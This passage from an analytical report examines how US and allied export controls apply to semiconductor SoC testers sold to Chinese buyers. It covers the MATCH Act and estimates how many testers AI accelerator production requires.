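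The back-end exclusion may also make it harder for BIS to use these letters for testers. Section 744.23 ties the letters to the uses it restricts, and ordinary testing isn't "production" under the advanced-chip provision. BIS would have a better case if it believed the fab wanted the tester for development.

### Repairs, updates and American staff

A tester needs calibration, spare cards, software updates and help from application engineers for years after delivery. Spare parts and software need the same checks as the machine, so a buyer added to the Entity List after delivery can lose access to both. A company may not service a machine it knows was exported illegally, because the EAR prohibit most dealings in such goods.

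A further rule, relevant to foreign-made testers, covers what US persons do with goods that aren't subject to the EAR. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, as in force in August 2026, requires a US person to have a licence to authorize the shipment of such goods, deliver them or service them if they will be used to develop or produce chips at an advanced fab belonging to a Chinese company. The rule also applies to goods in the electronics category when the person doesn't know whether the fab makes advanced chips.

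Two exceptions exempt most tester work from this rule. The first is the same exclusion for assembly, test and packaging that appears in section 744.23. The second covers individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country, if no Chinese company has a majority stake. An American engineer who repairs a tester in Shanghai for Japan's Advantest can rely on both.

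An American who works for a Chinese tester maker can't use the second exception. For an engineer in that position, whether a repair visit is legal could depend on whether the work involves testing finished chips or helping a fab develop a process. A freelancer with both Japanese and Chinese clients has to apply the rule to each job separately. The rule doesn't cover clerical staff.

A stricter list covers some equipment whatever its use, but it doesn't include SoC testers. The limits on work for Chinese military intelligence are much tighter. They cover almost any service, including testing, that an American knows may help such a user.

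### Four buyers of the same machine

Suppose Teradyne wants to ship a US-made SoC tester in 3B992 to China.

Teradyne needs a licence to supply a tester to Huawei, because Huawei is on the Entity List and its entry covers all items subject to the EAR. This applies whether Huawei wants the tester for phone chips or AI accelerators, and for production or research. BIS would probably refuse the licence application.

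**SMIC.** A sale to a SMIC company on the Entity List also needs a licence, even if the tester will only do wafer sort. Approval may be more likely than for Huawei. When BIS listed SMIC in 2020, it set a presumption of denial for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below and said it would consider other items case by case. A general-purpose tester isn't uniquely required for such chips. BIS has since tightened the terms for some SMIC sites, so Teradyne would have to check the entry for the site receiving the tester.

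**An unlisted test house that tests Huawei's chips** is the hardest of the four cases. The control list requires no licence, and the back-end exclusion removes ordinary testing from the advanced-chip provision. The Entity List applies if Huawei is a party to the sale, but being a customer of the test house doesn't by itself make Huawei a party. If the test house buys the machine for general use and runs it for many clients, Teradyne may well be able to ship it without a licence.

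The answer changes if Huawei pays for the tester, owns it or has it installed for its own use, since Huawei could then be a purchaser or the end user. Chip designers sometimes place their own testers at a test house. Footnote 1 also complicates the answer for foreign-made machines, because it can cover some goods used to produce parts that Huawei has ordered.

In May 2025 BIS warned that Ascend processors were probably made in breach of US rules and that companies dealing in them, including by servicing them, could be breaking the law. That warning applies much more directly to a tester maker that sends engineers to improve a test program for an Ascend processor than to one that sells general testing capacity.

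Amkor, an American assembly and test company, has a plant in Shanghai. Teradyne could normally ship a tester there without a licence, since testing is excluded as a back-end step and Amkor isn't on the Entity List. If Amkor wanted the tester for a use that the advanced-chip provision does restrict, BIS would presume approval because Amkor is headquartered in the United States. Teradyne would still have to ask whether the tester was for a listed Chinese customer.

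In the last two cases, the licence requirement may depend on facts that change after delivery. A test house could later sell the machine to Huawei, which would be a transfer within China that needs a licence under the EAR. When a commenter doubted that the US government could control equipment once it was in China, BIS replied that exporters typically have staff on site and that licence conditions help with oversight. Those safeguards are weaker for a tester that needed no licence when it was exported, especially at a plant that maintains its own machines.

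### How BIS uses packaging and test firms to enforce chip controls

The US government also relies on the back end to identify chips, because a foundry knows which process it used but may not know how powerful the finished product will be. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a customer can misstate a chip's performance and that the customer's contract may stop the foundry from examining the design file. In 2024, for example, researchers found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, in a Huawei Ascend processor, although TSMC wasn't allowed to supply Huawei.

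A dishonest customer could also use packaging to avoid scrutiny. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A designer could order two dies with 40 billion transistors each, both below that threshold, and have another company combine them into a package with 80 billion.

The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the starting assumption. When a foundry or an assembly and test company wants to export a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, BIS presumes that it is an AI chip for data centres, in entry 3A090.a. The company has to overcome that presumption or get a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that the presumption matters because 3A090.a then carried a worldwide licence requirement.

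The foundry could do so in three ways. It could make the chip for a designer that BIS has approved or that meets the conditions for "authorized" status. It could check the final package itself. Or it could use an approved assembly and test company, which packages the chip and confirms that the transistor count is below a limit. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, puts the basic limit at 30 billion transistors and the number of approved companies at 24, six of them South Korean, including Samsung and the test specialist Doosan Tesna.

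The packaging company knows which dies go into the product, so it can estimate the total transistor count from their area and the density of the process. This check isn't an electrical test, because an SoC tester doesn't count transistors. BIS chose process and transistor count because companies in the supply chain can verify them, whereas performance is hard to work out from a design file.

BIS extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April to 31 December 2026 (BIS, 2026). Designers that apply by then can keep authorized status for 180 days while BIS considers their applications.

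The November 2026 rule made the system stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change would give it oversight of companies that use chip production in third countries. According to 이, a designer can no longer rely on the foundry's own check or on an approved packaging company if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies if either is based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers now need approved or authorized status, or the exporter needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes the change as depending on where the designer or its parent is headquartered.

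이 describes the purpose as stopping Chinese companies from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, splitting their designs into dies below the limit and ordering them from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan. Part of the burden falls on honest small designers in the five added countries and the Korean companies that served them. The scheme also does little about chips that SMIC makes and a Chinese company packages, since neither company is likely to apply for a US licence.

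In January 2026 BIS gave testing another role in enforcement, this time for American chips that it may allow into China. BIS now considers some applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800.

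Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the exporter's description. BIS requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there, be free of Chinese control and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. The laboratory checks processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the chips' links to other chips. It can test a sample of its own choosing instead of every chip.

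The laboratory checks whether a working product is more powerful than its licence allows. It could probably do that with a server and benchmark software, without the SoC tester that a chipmaker uses to look for faults in every chip. Sampling should catch a shipment in which every chip is too powerful, but it could miss a few mixed in with permitted ones. If 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 were the wrong model and the laboratory tested 50 at random, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

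## Testers made outside the United States

The checks on buyers and uses apply only to goods that are subject to the EAR. A tester built in the United States always is, but one built in Japan, Malaysia, South Korea or Taiwan is subject only if it still counts as American despite final work abroad, contains more than a set share of controlled American parts, or was made using American technology in a way that brings it under one of the foreign direct product rules. If none of these applies, the sale needs no US licence, although American staff who work on it may still face restrictions.

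### Finishing an American machine abroad

In February 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $252 million on Applied Materials, a large American chip equipment maker, and its South Korean subsidiary. Applied had partly built ion implanters in Massachusetts, sent them to South Korea for assembly and testing, and shipped them from there to SMIC without a licence after BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. BIS considered the machines still subject to US export controls after the work in South Korea. The penalty was about twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows.

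Applied settled, so no court examined that reasoning, and the settlement doesn't set how much work must happen abroad before a machine counts as foreign-made. This leaves some doubt about testers, which are easy to build in stages because the cards and power supplies slide into a test head. If Teradyne sent a finished test head and cards from the US to Malaysia, and the plant there only installed and calibrated the cards, BIS could well treat the tester as a US machine. Teradyne would have a much better argument that the tester was foreign-made if the Malaysian plant built the cards from components and assembled the whole machine.

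### Counting the American parts

Under the de minimis rule, the EAR apply to a foreign-made tester going to China if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. A US part counts as controlled only if the exporter would need a licence to send that part to China by itself.

The price of an Advantest SoC tester averages roughly $1.8 million, which puts the 25% de minimis limit at $450,000. If a tester at that price contains $600,000 of American parts, but only $100,000 of that is for fast converters and programmable chips that need a licence for China, the controlled share is under 6%. The de minimis rule therefore doesn't bring the machine under the EAR.

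American tester cards usually don't count toward the 25% de minimis threshold for controlled US content, because they fall under 3B992 and can go to China without a licence. A foreign-made Teradyne tester could therefore be mostly American by value and still stay below the threshold. The calculation is based on the destination country, so uncontrolled parts still don't count when the buyer is on the Entity List.

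### Machines made with American technology

The foreign direct product rules can apply even when a machine contains no American parts. Each rule covers an item only if it meets two conditions, one about how it was made and one about where it is going or who will use it. The first condition usually covers items made directly with specified US technology or software, and items from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology.

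Two of the four rules that matter here are older and work through footnotes on the Entity List. Footnote 1 applies to Huawei, and footnote 4 to AI chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Both can apply to an SoC tester when one of these companies is a party to the sale. They also cover goods that will help produce or develop parts the listed company has ordered. The EAR count testing as production, and neither footnote excludes back-end work.

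When an unlisted Chinese test house buys a machine to test Ascend processors and Huawei isn't a party to the sale, a foreign-made tester may need a licence even though an American one wouldn't. This applies if the foreign-made tester meets the technology half of footnote 1 and the seller knows what the machine is for.

BIS added the other two rules in December 2024. The first covers certain advanced front-end machines and EUV mask inspection tools going anywhere in China, but not SoC testers. The second covers more equipment, including everything in 3B992, but only when the buyer or another party has a footnote 5 designation on the Entity List. Several SMIC companies and chip plants linked to Huawei have this designation.

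The technology condition in both December rules is unusually broad. A machine meets it if it contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment, as almost every chip factory does. BIS tells exporters to treat any chip in a machine as a warning sign that the rule applies, and an SoC tester contains thousands. A companion change cut the de minimis limit to zero for the same equipment and buyers if the machine contains an American chip.

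The footnote 5 rule does not seem to cover dedicated memory testers. It lists only codes for chipmaking equipment, and a tester built only for HBM probably belongs under 3A992.a or has no entry.

BIS's two December rules exempt shipments from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and most of the European Union, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore or Israel. The exemption depends on where the shipment comes from, so a Japanese company can't rely on it for a machine it ships from Malaysia. Footnotes 1 and 4 have no such exemption.

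### An Advantest machine and a Teradyne machine

Suppose Advantest builds a V93000 in Japan, and Teradyne builds an UltraFLEXplus in Malaysia, with enough of the work done there for the tester to count as foreign-made. Suppose also that both testers have less than 25% controlled US content.

| Buyer in China | Advantest, shipped from Japan | Teradyne, shipped from Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted test house with no listed customers | No US licence | No US licence |
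| SMIC company with footnote 5 | Probably no US licence | Licence needed |
| Huawei | Licence needed if Advantest used the specified US technology | Licence needed |
| Unlisted test house buying the machine for Huawei's chips | May need a licence, on the same condition | Probably needs a licence |

Teradyne is unlikely to avoid the technology test, because its engineers design its testers largely in the United States. Advantest's position is harder to judge from outside. The V93000 began at Hewlett-Packard, but its status depends on the technology and software behind today's version and the equipment in the plant that makes it. If Advantest shipped the same V93000 from Malaysia, the answer in the second row would change to "licence needed".

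The exemption makes the most difference in the second row. BIS exempted Japan from the December rules because it expected Japan to control sensitive equipment itself. That works for a lithography machine on Japan's own list, but not for a tester that neither government has listed.

### The supplier countries' own lists

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. They cover cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography and etching, plus one kind of inspection tool, for EUV masks. Additions in 2024 included scanning electron microscopes for examining chips, and quantum computers. None of these entries covers SoC testers. Japan does control the microwave testers in 3B002, because that entry comes from a list it shares with other governments. Japan's catch-all rules can also require a licence for an unlisted item with a suspected military use.

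South Korea has not adopted a control list like Japan's. Its companies mostly make memory testers, as Exicon, UniTest and YC do, or equipment used with SoC testers, such as Techwing's handlers. Because South Korea isn't exempt from the December 2024 US rules, US law can be stricter than Korean law for a Korean exporter. A handler specially designed for an SoC tester could come under 3B992 as an accessory, and would then need a US licence if the buyer has a footnote 5 designation on the Entity List.

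Taiwan restricts sales mainly according to who the buyer is. It added Huawei and SMIC to its list of controlled organisations in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need government permission to supply them. These companies include Chroma ATE, which makes SoC testers and system-level test equipment. Chroma may need both a Taiwanese and an American licence for a single sale to SMIC, while Advantest may need neither to ship SMIC a more capable machine from Japan.

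The Netherlands has no major maker of SoC testers. It controls exports of ASML's more advanced lithography machines and some deposition equipment, and in April 2025 it added certain measuring and inspection tools, which examine wafers but don't run finished circuits. Malaysia, where tester makers have plants, began requiring permits to export American AI chips in July 2025, but the rule doesn't cover the machines that test them.

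### Advantest's position in China

Advantest complies with US export rules, though it notes that applying them to Japan is "an issue in terms of international law". Its working group on US-China trade friction draws on staff in Japan and abroad. For particular customers, the group checks the percentage of US-origin items in a product and whether a direct product rule applies. If the company has concerns about a machine's intended use, it also gets a written assurance that the customer won't use the machine for a restricted purpose.

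These checks are sensible, but a written assurance is a fairly weak safeguard for a general-purpose machine, because a test house can give an honest assurance in March and accept a contract to test Ascend processors in September. Advantest might learn of the change if the test house asked for help with a test program, but probably not if its own engineers wrote it.

China has for years been among Advantest's largest regional markets, along with Taiwan and South Korea. Regional sales figures don't show how much of its Chinese business US rules could stop, because they combine sales to foreign-owned plants, Chinese test houses that aren't on the US Entity List, and any buyers that are. Advantest doesn't appear to publish how many licences it requests or what share of its Chinese sales depends on them. The present rules could probably stop only a minority of those sales, because the largest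 Chinese test groups aren't on the Entity List. Demand elsewhere also limits the financial risk. While AI chip makers are buying most of the testers Advantest can build, it can redirect machines it can't sell in China to buyers in Taiwan.

### The MATCH Act

The bill most likely to change this position is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes the bill's two mechanisms as independent. One would ban sales of certain "chokepoint" equipment to anyone in China. The other would cut off particular Chinese facilities from a much wider range of goods. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a statement from the House sponsor's office, says the second applies to all chip plants run by Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and the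 memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

Allied governments would get a deadline to adopt controls with the same practical effect as U.S. controls. If they missed it, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies' products. It could do this by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by restricting the American components inside them.

The bill's details changed several times in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) was the first version, and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed eleven days later. Baumgartner then offered a replacement in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

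| | House, 2 April | Senate, 13 April | House committee, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licence policy | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Control list codes in the equipment definition | 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, with exceptions allowed | 3B993, with exceptions allowed | 3B001, 3B002 and part of 3B993 |
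| Huawei and Hua Hong named in the facility definition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expires after five years | Yes | No | Yes |

The committee version also dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow features at very low temperatures. The Senate version is the most explicit about diplomacy. It would require officials to certify, before extending US controls to an ally's companies, that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially harm national security.

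### Would the Act cover testers?

None of the three versions lists 3B992, the entry for ordinary SoC testers. The two House versions list 3B002, but that entry doesn't cover SoC testers, despite its heading.

Officials could still add testers to the countrywide ban. All three versions tell them to look for chipmaking equipment that China doesn't produce in quantity and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The Senate set the quantity threshold at 75% of current demand from all the countries of concern, and judged quality by whether advanced chipmakers outside those countries would be equally willing to use the Chinese tool. A flagship SoC tester might well meet these conditions for control, depending on how good the Chinese alternatives are. But none of the versions defines "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", and a tester maker could argue that the phrase covers only machines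 that make chips.

Another clause adds equipment that already needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern", a group that includes Russia and North Korea as well as China. A 3B992 tester needs a US licence for Russia and North Korea, so the clause, read literally, could put it under the countrywide ban for China too. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, since it would cover a lot of ordinary equipment. The committee version narrows the clause to equipment with a presumption of denial, but that doesn't fully solve the problem, because the United States also refuses most licences for Russia.

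The second mechanism is much clearer. It covers "applicable items", which include any foreign-made product containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. It also covers products with any controlled US content. Practically every modern tester qualifies, whether from Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. Under the April versions, testers would therefore be applicable items, which can't go to the restricted facilities, but they wouldn't automatically be covered equipment, which can't go to China at all.

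The Act would affect Advantest mainly through its business with SMIC and similar companies. Unless Japan had adopted an equivalent restriction, a shipment from Japan that avoids the footnote 5 rule today would need a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The Act would also restrict servicing at these facilities, including remote work, calibration, software updates and "application support engineering". An Advantest engineer in Japan could need a licence to help SMIC with a test program over a video call.

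It is less certain whether independent test houses count as restricted facilities. Each version covers facilities that produce advanced-node chips, but none defines production or repeats section 744.23's exclusion for back-end work. BIS could carry that exclusion over when it writes the regulations. If it used the EAR's general definition of production instead, a test house that handled 7-nanometre processors could lose access to imported testers.

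The original House version reached more of Huawei's suppliers because it covered any facility "manufacturing at the direction of" Huawei. Like the Senate version, it also covered companies with a joint development or technology collaboration agreement with Huawei. A test house that develops test programs with Huawei might meet that description even if it has never bought a machine on Huawei's behalf. The committee version removed this language.

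Existing foreign-owned plants in China would mostly be exempt. Two of the versions limit this exemption to a "fabrication facility", which might not include a plant like Amkor's in Shanghai that only assembles and tests chips. The committee's term, "manufacturing facility", fits such a plant better.

### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Baumgartner proposed adding the MATCH Act to the House defence bill. By mid-July lawmakers were moving to add the act to the defence legislation, along with two bills on AI chips, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three. Senate Banking Committee chairman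 Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

House and Senate leaders released separate drafts on 8 December 2026 with identical language on export controls (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). The drafts give allies 150 days, so if the president signed the bill on 20 December, for example, the deadline would fall on 19 May 2027. They also require a licence for servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories, exempt factories in China with non-Chinese owners, and expire after five years. Neither chamber had voted on them by 9 December.

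Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) lists some of the equipment in the December text, including ASML's immersion lithography machines and advanced machines for hybrid bonding and thermocompression bonding, two ways of joining dies in a package. HBM makers use thermocompression bonding to stack memory dies. Lawmakers have thus extended the countrywide ban to part of the back end, but the examples don't include testers. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the equipment rules were weaker than those in the original bill. If the text keeps April's definition of applicable items, testers would still fall under the restrictions on particular facilities.

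A late scandal over smuggled AI chips helped the package gain support. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes that support to criticism from both parties over Nvidia leadership's compliance with export control laws. The scandal has little to do with the case for controlling equipment, but the bills are moving through Congress together.

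### Arguments for and against the Act

Supporters of the MATCH Act mostly argue that American restrictions are much less effective if a Chinese factory can buy a similar machine from a US ally. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says the Act "closes the allied gap". In *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances MATCH Act*, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast said that China couldn't make its own chips without these tools and probably wouldn't be able to for years. Semafor reported that three conservative groups had urged House leaders to include the bills in the final defence legislation, despite White House opposition.

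US controls on testers are stricter than allied controls, though the gap is narrower than for front-end machines. Teradyne needs a licence to ship a tester to a footnote 5 company from the United States or Malaysia, while Advantest probably doesn't need one to ship from Japan. Since Advantest has about two-thirds of the SoC tester market, a rule that stops only Teradyne poses little threat to China's advanced chipmakers. Mast's claim is harder to apply to testers, because a chipmaker can respond to a shortage of testers by testing less thoroughly.

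The Dutch government objects to the Act's reach beyond US borders, which it calls unacceptable between partners. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and travelled to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. Stan reports that ASML warned Dutch lawmakers that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of the company's sales are at risk.

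The Japanese company Advantest made a milder version of the Dutch complaint in its remark about international law, though it was talking about US export rules in general. A 2026 newsletter from Sen. Banks's office reproduces a report of "significant opposition in the tech industry" to all three bills. Beijing has denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow.

ASML's warning that the Act could backfire may apply more strongly to testers than to lithography machines, because a tester depends on years of software updates, spare cards and engineering help. A Chinese test house that expects to lose this support has a reason to try a domestic tester before any ban applies to it, even if the domestic tester is slower and the test house has to convert all its test programs.

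## Estimating how many testers AI chip production needs

The effect of losing imported testers on China's AI chip output depends partly on how many testers that output needs. Chipmakers and test houses rarely publish such numbers, but a short calculation gives a rough estimate and shows how many more testers would be needed if they were slower.

### The capacity formula

The calculation divides the tester time that a year's output needs by the time one tester can supply:

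> testers needed = accelerators per year × test seconds per good accelerator ÷ usable seconds per tester per year

"Accelerators per year" counts only accelerators that pass every test and ship. "Usable seconds" are the seconds a tester spends testing production chips. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, but maintenance, repairs and gaps between batches use up some of them. At 80% utilisation, a tester has about 25.2 million usable seconds.

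"Test seconds per good accelerator" is all the tester time behind each accelerator that ships, including time spent on parts that fail. A planner works it out for each insertion and adds up the results:

> tester seconds for one insertion = parts tested × seconds per part ÷ parts tested in parallel

Plants test dies at wafer sort and packages at final test. The number they test for each good accelerator depends on the yield, the share of parts that work. If 40% of dies work, a plant has to probe five to find the two it needs for a two-die accelerator.

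### An example with one million accelerators

Suppose a country makes one million accelerators a year, each with two compute dies, and 40% of its dies work. Each die takes 300 seconds at wafer sort. Each package takes 600 seconds in a single final test, and every package passes. The testers handle one part at a time and run 80% of the time. These are round numbers for illustration.

Wafer sort takes 1,500 seconds per accelerator (five dies at 300 seconds each) and final test takes 600, for a total of 2,100 seconds, or 35 minutes. A million accelerators need 2.1 billion seconds of tester time, or about 83 testers. If 80% of dies worked, the plant would probe 2.5 dies per accelerator on average. Test time per accelerator would fall to 1,350 seconds, and about 54 testers would be enough.

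Eighty-three testers is less than half of what Advantest alone seems to sell in China in a quarter. Advantest told investors in July 2026 that China accounted for about 19% of its sales and that SoC testers made up 80–85% of its China business. Sean gives the company's total sales for the preceding quarter as ¥367.5 billion. At an average price of about ¥275 million per tester, that comes to roughly 200 SoC testers for China in three months. Those machines test many kinds of chips, and some presumably go to foreign-owned plants.

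### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of this table changes one assumption in the example and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Tester seconds per accelerator | Testers per million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,100 | 83 |
| 80% of dies work | 1,350 | 54 |
| Tester rejects bad dies after 60 seconds | 1,380 | 55 |
| Tester probes two dies at once | 1,350 | 54 |
| One package in ten fails final test | 2,333 | 92 |
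| Testers run 60% of the time | 2,100 | 111 |
| Every test takes twice as long | 4,200 | 166 |

Die yield affects the number of testers needed less than the basic example suggests, because a tester can usually stop as soon as a die fails. If testers reject bad dies after 60 seconds, a plant needs 55 testers at 40% yield and 49 at 80%. The lower yield doubles the number of wafers the plant must process but adds only six testers. Stopping early saves less time if the chipmaker wants to use dies with a few bad cores, because the tester must then continue in order to find out which cores work.

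A package failure wastes more tester time because the plant has already tested its two good dies. If one package in ten fails, the plant needs about 11% more of both wafer sort and final test.

Parallel testing can save a lot of time, but power limits how many dies can run at once. *Burn-In at an Inflection Point* (Israni, 2026), a keynote at a chip-testing workshop, gives an example from burn-in, which uses different machines from testing. A wafer holds 80 dies that each draw 350 watts and need two hours of burn-in. Running them all together would take 28 kilowatts, but the equipment can supply only 3.5, so the plant has to run ten dies at a time and the wafer takes 16 hours. By the same capacity formula, a million two-die accelerators would need about 57 of these burn-in machines. If the power supply could handle all 80 dies at once, about seven would be enough.

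The formula also spreads production evenly over the year, which a plant launching a new chip can't do. If half of the million accelerators had to ship in one quarter, the plant would need 166 testers for that quarter, and many of them would sit idle afterwards.

### What a slower tester would cost

If testers took twice as long on every test, the plant would need 166 of them instead of 83, along with more probers, handlers and floor space. This would use up capital, but a chipmaker that could buy enough of the slower machines could still ship the same number of accelerators.

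Halving a tester's data rate doesn't necessarily double the test time. Suppose shifting scan patterns takes 60% of the test time and the rest is spent waiting for voltages to settle and making measurements. Halving the data rate then adds 60% to the total time, and the plant needs about 133 testers. The test could take even longer if the slower tester also had too little memory and had to keep reloading its patterns.

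The formula doesn't help when a tester can't do the job at all. If a chip needs 1,000 amps at a steady voltage and the tester can supply only 300, buying more testers won't fix the problem. The plant would have to combine power supplies, test part of the chip at a time, or leave the full-power check to system-level test.

### What published test times imply

The most specific public test times come from Data Gravity's *The Chip Testing Bottleneck*, an investment article on the website of the venture capital firm Wing. According to the article, testing a phone processor takes about 30 to 60 seconds, while testing a Blackwell-class accelerator can take "well over 20 minutes" on the same equipment. It gives no source for either figure and doesn't divide the 20 minutes between wafer sort and final test.

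That omission makes a large difference. If 20 minutes covers all the SoC tester time for each finished accelerator, making a million accelerators requires about 48 testers. If it covers only final test, and each die still takes 300 seconds, the total rises to about 107 testers. The article's summary list labels the figure as time per die, which would require about 262 testers, assuming five dies probed per accelerator, a 600-second final test and no early rejection.

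An accelerator simpler than Blackwell should need less test time. Advantest's chief executive said Blackwell needs three to four times as much as Hopper. If Blackwell's total is 20 minutes, Hopper's would be five to seven, and a million Hopper-class chips would need only 12 to 16 testers. This estimate is rough because the ratio, as Tom's Hardware reports it, covers dozens of tests on different tools, some of which probably aren't SoC testers.

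Data Gravity's figures are also hard to reconcile. The article says testing costs 5–7% of the selling price for the most complex AI packages and elsewhere prices such chips at $30,000 to $70,000, which implies a testing cost of at least $1,500 per chip. But a $1.8 million tester that lasts five years and runs 80% of the time costs about $51 an hour, or about $17 for 20 minutes. Staff, probe cards, burn-in, system-level test and the test house's profit would have to account for nearly all of the rest. Either the percentage is too high or an accelerator spends much longer than 20 minutes in test.

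Industry purchases also suggest that real needs may be higher than in the example. Ten million accelerators a year would need about 830 testers on the original assumptions. RCR Wireless' *Advantest rises on the AI tide* reports that Advantest alone planned to raise its output from 3,000 testers to 5,000 in 2026. Many of those machines test server CPUs, network chips and phone processors, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But plants probably need more testers than the formula gives, because they repeat some tests at different temperatures, set machines aside for engineering work and keep spare capacity for new products.

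A range of 50 to 300 SoC testers per million accelerators seems reasonable for a chip as complex as Blackwell. The upper end allows for slow tests and poor utilisation, but is still small compared with the thousands of SoC testers the industry buys each year.

### High-bandwidth memory needs its own testers

HBM production adds to the number of testers needed, but it uses different machines, usually in a different company's factory. The memory maker tests each memory die on the wafer, stacks the good ones on a base die, and tests the finished stack before selling it. A stack that passes is called a "known good stacked die". A shortage of memory testers would therefore limit the supply of HBM to accelerator makers.

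The brokerage Soochow Securities estimated in July 2026 that HBM needs more than 15 test steps, compared with three or four for ordinary memory, and about five to six times as many memory testers. Sina summarises the brokerage's report in *机构：AI算力催生HBM带动测试机新需求，国产设备商加速突破* (2026).

The two parts of the estimate are roughly consistent. Fifteen test steps for HBM is 3.75 to 5 times the three or four for ordinary memory. Needing five or six times the testers would mean that each HBM step takes up to 60% more tester time than an ordinary memory step, or that the number of HBM steps is closer to 20. Either is plausible, since a plant may not be able to test as many HBM stacks at once as ordinary memory chips. But the summary doesn't give the basis for the comparison, and five times as many testers per gigabyte is a different claim from five times as many per wafer.

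The multiple has little independent support. 中财网's *AI算力狂飙 HBM测试机国产替代加速* (2026) gives the same figures on the same day and attributes them to an unnamed research report, which is almost certainly Soochow's. Data Gravity says that HBM3E takes about twice as long to test as HBM2E, an earlier generation, and HBM4 longer still. That supports the direction of Soochow's estimate, but it compares HBM with older HBM. Soochow was also recommending shares in Chinese memory tester makers, which would benefit from high demand.

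The capacity formula works for HBM too, but neither Soochow nor Data Gravity gives test times in seconds. As an illustration, suppose an accelerator has eight stacks of 12 memory dies each, or 96 dies in total. Each die takes 600 seconds to test on the wafer, with 200 dies tested at once, and each finished stack takes another 600 seconds, with 16 stacks tested at once. Ignoring failures and the base dies, each accelerator needs 588 seconds of tester time, or about 23 memory testers per million accelerators. If the plant could test only four stacks at a time, it would need 59 testers per million. The number of units tested at once therefore matters even more for HBM than for processors.

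If a memory maker moved 10% of its output to HBM, and that tenth needed 5.5 times as many testers as before, the company would need 45% more testers in total. According to Sina, Soochow expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to begin mass production of HBM3E in 2027, so much of China's demand for HBM testers may still be to come.

### Prices in 2026

Advantest's latest quarterly sales support the rough average price of $1.8 million for an SoC tester. Sean reports SoC tester sales of ¥353.3 billion for July to September 2026. At 5,000 machines a year, that is about ¥283 million each, or a little under $1.9 million.

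At $1.8 million each, the 83 testers in the example cost about $150 million. Doubling the test time raises that to $300 million. Israni values a finished AI package at $20,000 to $40,000 or more, so a million of them are worth at least $20 billion. Even at $300 million, the testers would cost about 1.5% of the value of one year's output, and the plant could use them for several years. A Chinese company that can make and sell a million accelerators can afford to test them, even if testers cost two or three times as much as this estimate.

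Prices may rise somewhat. In July, Advantest said it was considering whether to pass on part of the higher cost of DRAM, depending on the application and the customer.

### How long buyers wait

The evidence on delivery times is mixed. 中财网's *爱德万AI测试业绩暴增94% 长川科技复制路径正当时* (2026) reported in August that buyers were waiting nearly a year for some models from foreign makers, based on an unnamed brokerage's note that didn't identify the models. The note gave the long waits as one reason to buy shares in Changchuan, a Chinese tester maker.

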